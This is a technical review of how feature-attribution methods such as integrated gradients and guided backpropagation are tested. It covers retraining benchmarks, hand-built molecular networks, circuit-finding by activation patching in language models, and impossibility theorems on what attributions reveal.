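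One column of the table keeps only the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels, and the other keeps only the highest-ranked tenth. For GBP and IG, either tenth gives better accuracy than a random tenth. This is probably because Hooker and colleagues ranked signed scores, which put the most negative pixels at the bottom, and those may matter as much as the most positive ones. When they squared the scores first, so that only their size counted, all three methods did slightly better than random. Much of the poor result for GBP and IG may therefore come from how the test ranked negative scores.

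Squaring alone does not explain the last row. Hooker and colleagues produced those maps by adding noise to 15 copies of the image, squaring the map for each copy and averaging the results. They noticed that removing pixels in the order these maps ranked them deleted whole objects, while the basic methods' rankings deleted scattered pixels. A retrained network can guess scattered pixels from their neighbours but not a whole object such as a bird.

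This gives smooth maps an advantage unrelated to the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed maps in ways that used neither the model nor the data. Such processing cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR score. On three image datasets, they traced the improvement to a bias towards blurry maps, and they found the same pattern in ROAD, a variant of the test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect on CIFAR-10. Its own method scored slightly below Grad-CAM at first, but about the same once its maps were smoothed. For IG and GBP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed.

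The shape of the removed area can also reveal the correct label. On Birdsnap, accuracy for GBP was 55.47% with half the pixels removed and rose to 59.76% with 90% removed. The images with 90% removed contain fewer original pixels, so the extra accuracy probably came from the pattern of grey, which may well outline the bird. If so, GBP's tendency to reproduce the image counts against it in this test for a reason unrelated to which pixels the first network used.

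### What a retrained network can tell us

Retraining removes one confound, but the network being tested is then no longer the one the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

The difference is easy to see with three features. Let $x_1=z+\eta$ and $x_2=x_3=\eta$, where $z$ is the signal and η is noise. A linear model can recover the signal as

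$$x_1-\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac12x_3=z$$

Setting $x_3$ to zero changes the output to $z+\eta/2$, so this model relies on $x_3$. But a retrained model can recover $z$ perfectly from $x_1-x_2$, so ROAR would rate $x_3$ as unimportant.

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has this structure. They generated data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative, and added noise that all 16 shared. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the informative features began to be removed. They took this as evidence that retraining is necessary. However, a least-squares model fitted to such data puts weight on the 12 uninformative features to subtract the shared noise, so the quick drop without retraining correctly reflected what that model used.

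ROAR therefore suits someone who wants to know where a dataset's information lies, but a poor ROAR score is weak evidence against a map used to explain why a particular network gave a particular answer. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that IG did poorly on ROAR despite satisfying its axioms, and concluded that benchmarks are necessary. This result shows that satisfying the axioms doesn't guarantee a good score, but it doesn't show that IG misdescribed the network.

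### Networks built by hand

Other tests start from a task with a known answer. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) describes two such image benchmarks. XAI-TRIS consists of synthetic 8×8 images with an exact mask of the relevant pixels, in four increasingly nonlinear types of task. CLEVR-XAI pairs photorealistic scenes with questions and a mask of the objects each question concerns. In both, the mask shows what a network ought to use, but a trained network may have found a shortcut, in which case a correct map would disagree with the mask. The same doubt applies to Yona and Greenfeld's two-object images.

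Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, removed this doubt by setting all the weights themselves. They built 14 graph neural networks, each of which detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds. In such a network, every atom other than hydrogen is a node, and in each layer the atoms send messages along their bonds. The input for an atom is a list of zeros with a 1 for its element and another for its number of hydrogens. The message from atom $i$ to atom $j$ multiplies three factors:

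$$m_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^TW_{\text{from}})\odot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^TW_{\text{to}})\odot\mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^TW_e)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ describe the two atoms, $e_{ij}$ describes the bond, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With suitable weights, an entry of the message is 1 if the sender, receiver and bond are all of the required kind, and 0 otherwise. The network sums the messages each atom receives, adds a bias, and applies a ReLU. For example, to detect a nitrogen with single bonds to at least four carbons, it counts the carbons and subtracts 3. Later layers combine such features into larger ones until one atom has everything the motif requires.

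Matuszek and colleagues checked each network on molecules that contain the motif and on more than five million that don't, and found no errors. The reference answer for a molecule is the set of atoms in its motifs. They scored the methods by AUC, comparing the motif's atoms with the other atoms in the same molecule. They tried two final steps, one that takes the strongest detection in the molecule and one that caps the output at 1.

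| Method | Mean AUC, strongest detection | Mean AUC, capped output |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| IG | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

SubgraphX, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are methods designed for graphs. The last two did little better than guessing (0.5).

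With the capped output, the gradient is zero for every atom. If $p$ is the strength of the detection at the only atom that completes the motif, the output is $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p)$, the one-ReLU function that Sundararajan and colleagues used in 2017 to motivate IG. The test therefore strongly favours IG, especially since IG's all-zero baseline represents a molecule with no atoms. Matuszek and colleagues did not test GBP, but its rule implies a blank map for every molecule, because the signal that reaches the inner ReLU is never positive and the backward ReLU sets it to zero.

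When the final step takes a maximum, gradient-based methods lose accuracy because the gradient reaches only one copy of the motif. If a molecule contains two copies, the atoms in the other copy score zero.

### How a methyl group misleads integrated gradients

With the capped output, IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. For the other three, it made mistakes in 39 of 7,660 molecules (Pattern 1), 173 of 1,137 (Pattern 4) and 2 of 31 (Pattern 5).

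Pattern 4 contains a nitrogen attached to three carbons in the motif. In one molecule, the nitrogen is also attached to a methyl carbon outside the motif, and IG scored this carbon higher than two of the motif's atoms. Because the weights are known, Matuszek and colleagues could trace the reason.

At the point α on the way from the baseline, every input is multiplied by α. A message is a product of three inputs, so it has the value $\alpha^3$. The feature that detects four carbons is then

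$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3-3)$$

which stays off until α is about 0.91. If the methyl carbon's own input rises by a further small amount ε, the value inside the ReLU rises by $\alpha^2\varepsilon$. Once the feature is on, this increase travels through the later layers to the output. The methyl carbon's gradient is therefore positive shortly before the end of the path, with a peak near α = 0.98, and IG adds it to the score.

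The reference answer leaves out the methyl group because the network detects the motif without it. The network has one circuit for a nitrogen with three carbons and another for a nitrogen with four, so if the methyl group is removed completely, the three-carbon circuit activates and the output stays at 1. But when Matuszek and colleagues faded the methyl group in gradually, the output fell to 0 partway through. A partly present methyl group is enough to block the three-carbon circuit but too weak to activate the four-carbon one.

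Whether IG is wrong about this molecule depends on the question being asked. The methyl group is irrelevant to the rule that the network applies to real molecules, but the four-carbon circuit does use it to produce this output. IG also takes account of inputs with fractions of atoms, which do not correspond to real molecules. The failure on Pattern 5 is harder to defend. When the other atoms are at full strength, fading a carbon outside the motif in or out never changes the output, but IG still gives that carbon credit near the end of the path, where all the atoms are slightly dimmed.

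Matuszek and colleagues used this mechanism to design a network that makes IG fail. They started with Pattern 12, where IG had ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules, and added layers that copy each feature only if the atom has a neighbour. Every atom in a real molecule with more than one atom has a neighbour, so the extra layers don't affect the network's output. Along IG's path, however, each copying step multiplies the signal by the neighbours' dimmed values, and atoms outside the motif gain credit. With the added layers, IG ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.60% of molecules, although its mean AUC was still 0.97.

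The two networks give the same output for every molecule tested, but IG explains them differently. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the axiom applies only to networks that agree on all inputs, and these disagree on inputs with fractional atoms. The axiom therefore doesn't guarantee that two networks will receive the same explanations, even if they agree on every input a user will ever give them. Guided IG and other remedies for noise along the path might reduce the problem, but the test did not include them.

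IG's near-perfect average also depends on the design of the networks. Matuszek and colleagues built another network from a standard type of layer to detect fluorine and a carbonyl group (a carbon with a double bond to oxygen) in the same molecule. IG's mean AUC was 0.708, and it was not perfect on any of 9,999 molecules. One reason is that this network represents oxygen by a list of zeros, the same as a missing atom, so IG cannot credit the oxygen, just as it cannot credit black pixels when the baseline is black.

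The main weakness of hand-built networks is that people don't train networks to resemble them. Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how often these failures occur in trained networks, and they warn against using the benchmark as a leaderboard. Their scores also sum absolute values for each atom, so a method could get every sign wrong and still receive a perfect score.

### Replacing activations in a language model

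Researchers can't know a trained network's whole computation in advance, but they can measure the effect of changing one part of it. Activation patching does this with a pair of prompts. For example, a language model should follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet" with "is". Researchers run the model on the first prompt, replace one internal activation with its value from the second, and record how much the preference for "are" falls.

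The number of runs grows with the number of parts. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components, and each needs a separate run. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from one gradient computation by multiplying the change in a component's output by the gradient at the receiving component. This is gradient times input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline, and it fails in the same way where the output is flat.

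Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore replaced the single gradient with an average, as in IG. Their method, EAP-IG, gives the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score

$$(z'_u-z_u)^T\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z'+\tfrac km(z-z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the two runs, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ is a loss that rises as the model's answer gets worse. Five steps were enough in practice.

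This differs slightly from IG for the activation $z_u$ because the path runs between the prompts, and the activation need not change at a steady rate along it. If a single activation instead moved in a straight line while the rest of the input stayed fixed, completeness would guarantee that IG's total score approaches the measured effect, which is the known answer, as the number of steps increases.

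Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 small. They used the scores to select a circuit, a small set of edges meant to carry out the task, and replaced the activations on all other edges with corrupted ones. A circuit is faithful if this preserves the model's performance. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. On a scale where 1 is the whole model's performance, the gap was about 0.1 on a task about years and at least 0.2 on one about capitals. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. But on a task about who receives an object, both methods levelled off at 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

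The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG does better because it estimates the measured effects more accurately. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the patching results, higher than EAP's on every task. However, its total error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with patching than EAP's did. The improvement was confined to roughly the 50 most important edges, which matter most for a circuit.

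The two reference answers can also conflict. In a task about categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), a version of EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, and neither circuit based on real patching did as well. Hanna and colleagues suspected that EAP-IG had missed components that work against the right answer. Another possible reason is that patching tests one edge at a time. Suppose the output is $\min(1,a+b)$ and both $a$ and $b$ are 1. Removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so patching gives both a score of 0, but removing both reduces the output to 0. IG from (0,0) gives each 1/2. Patching can therefore measure each edge's effect correctly without fully showing what the circuit needs.

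### Later comparisons on language models

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for finding circuits, compares several versions of these methods. One of its measures, CPR, is based on the share of the model's performance that circuits of various sizes recover. EAP-IG scored higher than EAP in all eleven listed combinations of task and model when both used corrupted prompts. Interpolating between prompts matched or beat interpolating each layer's activations in ten of the eleven. Its highest score was 3.20, so the circuits did better than the whole model. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, so a high score does not always mean a more accurate account of the model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) also stresses that such results depend on the chosen measure of output, and validates its own measure before searching for circuits.

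*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) both change the backward pass, as GBP did, and test the result on MIB.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates directly with measured patching, on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. If $M$ is the output, $a$ an activation and δ the change made by patching, the true effect is

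$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^TH\delta+\dots$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang add the second, which takes one more backward pass, and for large changes they divide δ into several steps and correct each one. For $M=a^2$, with $a$ going from 1 to 2, the true effect is 3, the first term gives 2, and the correction supplies the missing 1. The five-step sum for IG gives 3.2.

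On their hardest setting, the multi-step correction was more accurate with ten units of computation than integrated gradients (IG) was with 35. With equal computation, the correction was 1.2 percentage points more accurate. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, they estimate that IG would need about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

The one-step correction can miss a change that IG detects. Suppose the effect follows the one-ReLU function and patching moves the activation from 2 to 0. The true change is −1, but both derivatives are zero at 2, so the corrected estimate is still 0. Zhang and Wang's theory assumes smooth functions, which excludes this case, but a smooth function can be almost as flat. Using several steps solves the problem, as IG does, because some of the steps fall where the function slopes.

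### Rankings that depend on the test

In the tests on hand-built networks and language-model circuits, averaging gradients along a path helped where the output had levelled off. But in ROAR, IG did worse than the plain gradient on all three datasets with 90% of the pixels removed. Redundancy may explain part of this difference, since a retrained network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, while a hand-built network no longer detects a motif once one of its atoms is gone.

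GBP's rank varies even among removal tests. Binder and colleagues, who blurred regions without retraining, found it much better than IG. In ROAR, GBP beat IG at every threshold on Food 101, but on ImageNet it did better only up to 70% removal and did worse at 90%. When its maps were squared and averaged over noisy copies, GBP was among the best methods on Birdsnap, where it cut accuracy to about 5%. Hanna and colleagues did not test GBP either, so its record against a known answer consists mostly of removal tests, which do not check class sensitivity.

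## Whether attributions reveal how a model responds to change, 2022–2026

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if its input changed. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark on the X-ray. Activation patching answers such questions by making the change and running the model. Using the attribution scores instead would take less computation, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients (IG) cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing.

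Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, two of the properties that Sundararajan and colleagues presented as virtues of IG. It also covers SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value. As an example of the practice they criticize, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

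### A test between two hypotheses

Suppose a user wants to know how the output of a model $f$ responds when one feature of an input $x$ moves by up to δ in either direction and the other features stay fixed. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores $A(f)$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(A(f))$.

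Bilodeau and colleagues measure the user's success by two rates. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. (This sensitivity has nothing to do with the sensitivity axioms.) Both are worst cases over the models that fit each hypothesis, $\mathcal F_0$ and $\mathcal F_1$:

$$\mathrm{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\big[1-h(A(f))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(A(f))$$

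A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. A user who always rejects has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. The two rates sum to 1 under any such random guessing, and the theorem states that the sum never exceeds 1 with a complete and linear method.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature's baseline value must differ from its input value by more than δ, or, if the baseline is a distribution, some of it must lie that far away. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The second condition concerns the models a user cannot rule out in advance, and the network in use may be much better behaved than the worst of them.

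### Two models with the same score

One feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f_1(x)=x,\qquad f_2(x)=\begin{cases}2x & x\le 0.75\\ 3-2x & x>0.75\end{cases}$$

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so by completeness IG gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But at the input, $f_1$ is rising with a slope of 1 and $f_2$ is falling with a slope of −2. Suppose that when the user sees a score of 1, they reject "rising" with probability $h$. Then specificity is at most $1-h$ because of $f_1$, and sensitivity is at most $h$ because of $f_2$, so their sum is at most 1.

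The rest of the proof shows how to build such pairs for any two behaviours. Each function keeps the desired shape near the input, then follows a straight line from the edge of that neighbourhood to the baseline, with the slope chosen so that the total change equals the desired score. For $f_2$, the neighbourhood starts at 0.75, where the output is 1.5, so the line needs a slope of 2 to reach 0 at the baseline. The same method can also give different scores to functions that behave identically near the input. For example, $\max(x, 0.75)$ agrees with $f_1$ everywhere from 0.75 upward, but its score is 0.25.

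The constructed models ignore any additional features. Linearity, in the form Bilodeau and colleagues use, then makes the scores of those features zero, and the one active feature gets the whole change in output. The dummy axiom would give the same result. Guided IG and IDGI are not linear, but they satisfy completeness and give no credit to ignored features, so they also give both models the same scores. Changing the path or the division of credit therefore does not avoid the problem, which comes from completeness. Completeness ties the scores to the output at the baseline, which may be far from the changes the user is asking about.

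Guided Backpropagation (GBP) is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, but it fails on the same example. A network can compute $f_2$ near the input as $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.75)$. The backward ReLU discards the signal of −4, so GBP gives a score of 2, while the true slope is −2.

Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. IG satisfies both completeness and linearity, but its scores are not guaranteed to show how a model responds to change.

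### Recourse and spurious features

Recourse means finding out what a person should change to alter a decision. Bilodeau and colleagues study a simple version of the task, in which the goal is to determine whether the output is higher on average when a feature increases by at most δ or when it decreases by at most δ. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ are two banks' approval scores and the feature is income. An applicant at $x=1$ gets the same positive attribution from both, but a small raise would lower the applicant's score at the second bank. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven had already shown that continuous attribution methods can fail at recourse near a model's decision boundary. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies at any input that meets its conditions.

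The other task is to detect a spurious feature, one that the model should ignore, such as the watermark. Neither a low score nor a high one settles the matter:

- Let the output be $2x$ up to 0.5 and $2-2x$ after it. It is 0 at both the baseline and the input 1, so the score is 0, although the output falls steeply as the feature rises past 1.
- The one-ReLU function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to motivate IG gets a score of 1 at the input 2, although small changes there have no effect at all. For the question of what a small change would do, the gradient's answer of 0, which IG was meant to correct, is the right one.

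(The formal definition of this task has a slip. It asks whether the output itself is zero near the input, so a model with a constant positive output could count as sensitive to the feature. The main theorem still covers the intended question, since one can choose a flat function and a sloping one as the two behaviours.)

Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that the plain gradient always detects local sensitivity if the changes are small enough. This is true for any single model, but they state it for a whole class of models with a single bound δ on the size of the changes, while their proof chooses δ separately for each model. For any δ, a function that is flat within δ/2 of the input and steep beyond that has gradient 0 at the input, as a constant function does. The claim can be repaired by assuming a limit on how fast slopes change. ReLU networks violate that assumption at every kink, so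 a zero gradient gives no information about the function beyond the nearest kink.

### How often the sign is wrong

Because a worst case might be rare in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also analyzed the average case over the simple models $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input at $x=1$. They conclude that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

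The proof drops a term, however, and is valid only if the baselines average to 0 while their $n$-th powers average more than 1/2. No single baseline can meet both conditions, so the result does not cover IG as people normally use it, with one baseline. For a baseline of 0, direct calculation gives a score of $a-1$ and a slope of $na-1$, so the signs disagree when $a$ lies between $1/n$ and 1. This happens about 15% of the time for parabolas ($n=2$) and 30% for $n=10$.

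### Experiments on trained networks

The experiments used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset, each from a different random seed. The image networks averaged 99%, 90% and 80% accuracy, respectively, and the networks for the four tabular classification tasks averaged between 80% and 100%.

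They then took 20 test inputs and moved one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in each direction, to measure how the network responded. For images, they sampled ten pixels. In the recourse test, the user predicts that the output rises with the feature if the feature's score exceeds a threshold. In the test for spurious features, the user looks only at the size of the score and tries to identify features whose effects are larger than the effects of 80% of a comparison group. They tried 40 thresholds to plot the trade-off between the two success rates.

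SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost every plot. On the tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the input. On images, every method was close to random guessing. IG generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum.

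Part of this result probably comes from how the scores are interpreted in the recourse test. IG multiplies the average slope by the feature's difference from the baseline, so the score changes sign when the feature is below the baseline. For the linear model $f(x)=2x$ with a baseline of 0, the score at $x=-1$ is −2, although the output rises with $x$. In the tabular data, zero was the average of each feature, so many values were below a baseline of zeros. The raw sign would therefore often be wrong even for a linear model, and SHAP has the same problem. No feature can be below a baseline set at its minimum, which may be why that version did better. A fairer test would first divide each score by the feature's difference from the baseline. This does not affect the theorem, which allows the user to process the scores in any way.

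The image results are hard to interpret for a different reason. A single pixel has very little influence on a classifier, and Bilodeau and colleagues mention that for the smallest changes they tried, the computed output sometimes stayed the same. People usually read a saliency map by regions, and this experiment did not test whether a region's scores predict the effect of changing that region.

### Better questions, stronger assumptions and direct queries

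One reply to the theorem is that IG has a different purpose. If its scores explain the difference between two outputs, as Cui and Fan propose, then a score of 1 is correct for both $f_1$ and $f_2$. This is a good defence of the formula, but it does not justify using IG to advise a loan applicant.

Another reply is that users often know more about a model than the theorem allows. If the model is linear, dividing a score by the distance from the baseline gives the exact slope. Limiting how steep the model can be is not enough, since $f_2$ never has a slope steeper than 2, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their result survives such a limit. Limiting how fast the slope can change does help. Suppose the slope in feature $i$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, and let $D$ be the distance from baseline to input. Then

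$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{x_i-x'_i}-\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\right|\le\frac{KD}{2}$$

In the one-dimensional example $D$ is 1, so a score of 1 guarantees that the output is rising at the input if $K$ is below 2. At larger distances, the same guarantee requires a smaller $K$. A uniform mid-grey photograph with 150,528 values between 0 and 1 is 194 units from a black baseline, so $K$ would have to be tiny.

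The remaining option is to change the input and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for spurious features if the output changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any feature. The user tries $n$ random changes of up to δ and concludes that the model is sensitive if any of them has an effect. This never raises a false alarm. According to the theorem, for one feature it detects an effect of size ε with a probability of

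$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L=1$, a 5% change in the feature and an effect of 1%, five queries would give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features that change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, an estimated 20,000 queries would give a chance of more than 90%.

These figures are too optimistic, because the proof assumes that the largest effect occurs well inside the range of changes. If it occurs at the edge, only half as much of the range reveals it, and one feature needs 11 random queries for a 90% chance of detection. With ten features, that share of the range is halved for each feature, and the number rises to about 22 million. Evenly spaced queries work much better than random ones. Under the same assumptions, three are certain to detect the effect of one feature, and a grid of $3^{10}$, or 59,049, is certain to detect it for ten. (Each count excludes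 one run on the original input, for comparison.) Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which implies that no strategy can reliably detect the effect for ten features with fewer than about 900 queries.

Querying the model about one feature can thus take less computation than IG, which needs 20 to 300 gradient computations. But IG scores every feature with those computations, whereas three queries for each value in a photograph would take about 450,000 runs of the model. The number of queries also depends on $L$, which is hard to know for a trained network. If $L$ is 10, a single feature takes 26 evenly spaced queries instead of three.

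### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, present a different negative result, about what happens when someone trains the same kind of model again. This preprint argues that no ranking of correlated features can have three properties at once:

- It is faithful if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's own attributions do.
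- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair. (This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.)

The attributions here are global, meaning one nonnegative number per feature for the whole model, such as the average size of its SHAP values.

The four-line proof assumes the "Rashomon property", which means that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

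For example, suppose two features are always equal in the training data. One network might learn to output $x_1$ and another $x_2$, and their outputs would match on every training image. At the input (1,1) with a baseline of (0,0), IG gives (1,0) for the first network and (0,1) for the second. Both attributions are correct because the networks rely on different features.

The theorem therefore matters when someone uses one network's map to draw conclusions about the data, or about the next network trained on it. It does not count against IG as an explanation of one fixed network, because with only one model, stability is automatic and the ranking by that model's scores is faithful by definition. Caraker and colleagues make this distinction. However, they misreport the earlier theorem, claiming that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

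They checked their work in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The code contains 305 theorems and lemmas, with no step left unproved. But it starts from 16 axioms, some of which describe how boosted decision trees behave and hold only roughly in practice. The basic impossibility uses none of these axioms and takes only the Rashomon property as a premise. Its proof is four lines long, so few readers would have doubted that the conclusion follows from the premise. The Lean check confirms that it does, but doesn't establish whether real training satisfies the premise.

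Caraker and colleagues argue that two features can swap places in an attribution ranking from one trained model to another whenever they play symmetric roles in the data and the training procedure favours neither. Part of the argument assumes that exact ties almost never happen, and they acknowledge that their proof of that part is informal. The argument depends on symmetry rather than correlation, so independent features of equal importance could also swap places, while correlated features of unequal importance may not. In 50 boosted-tree models of a breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons between models, but another pair with a correlation of 0.82 did so in 2%.

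Neural networks were less stable than the trees. Across 20 small networks trained on the same data, 380 of the 435 pairs of features changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. Some of these changes might have been noise, because the attributions came from a version of SHAP that relies on random sampling. But when Caraker and colleagues recomputed the attributions of a single network 20 times, only 47 pairs exceeded that 10% threshold, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks. The experiment did not use IG, but IG attributions would also reflect such differences, as they do in the example with two equal features.

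They propose averaging the attributions of many models and reporting a tie between features that cannot be separated. For the most unstable pair of features in the cancer data, averages over 25 models still changed order 29.8% of the time, and averages over 50 never did. The result for 50 probably means little, because they had only 50 models to draw from, and by their formula it takes about 120 models to bring the rate down to 5%.

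Averaging also changes what the scores describe. In the example with two equal features, the average over both networks is (1/2, 1/2), which gives $x_2$ half the credit even though the first network ignores it. Caraker and colleagues therefore recommend that, when debugging a model already in use, people report that model's own scores next to the average, with a warning that another training run might have ranked the features differently.
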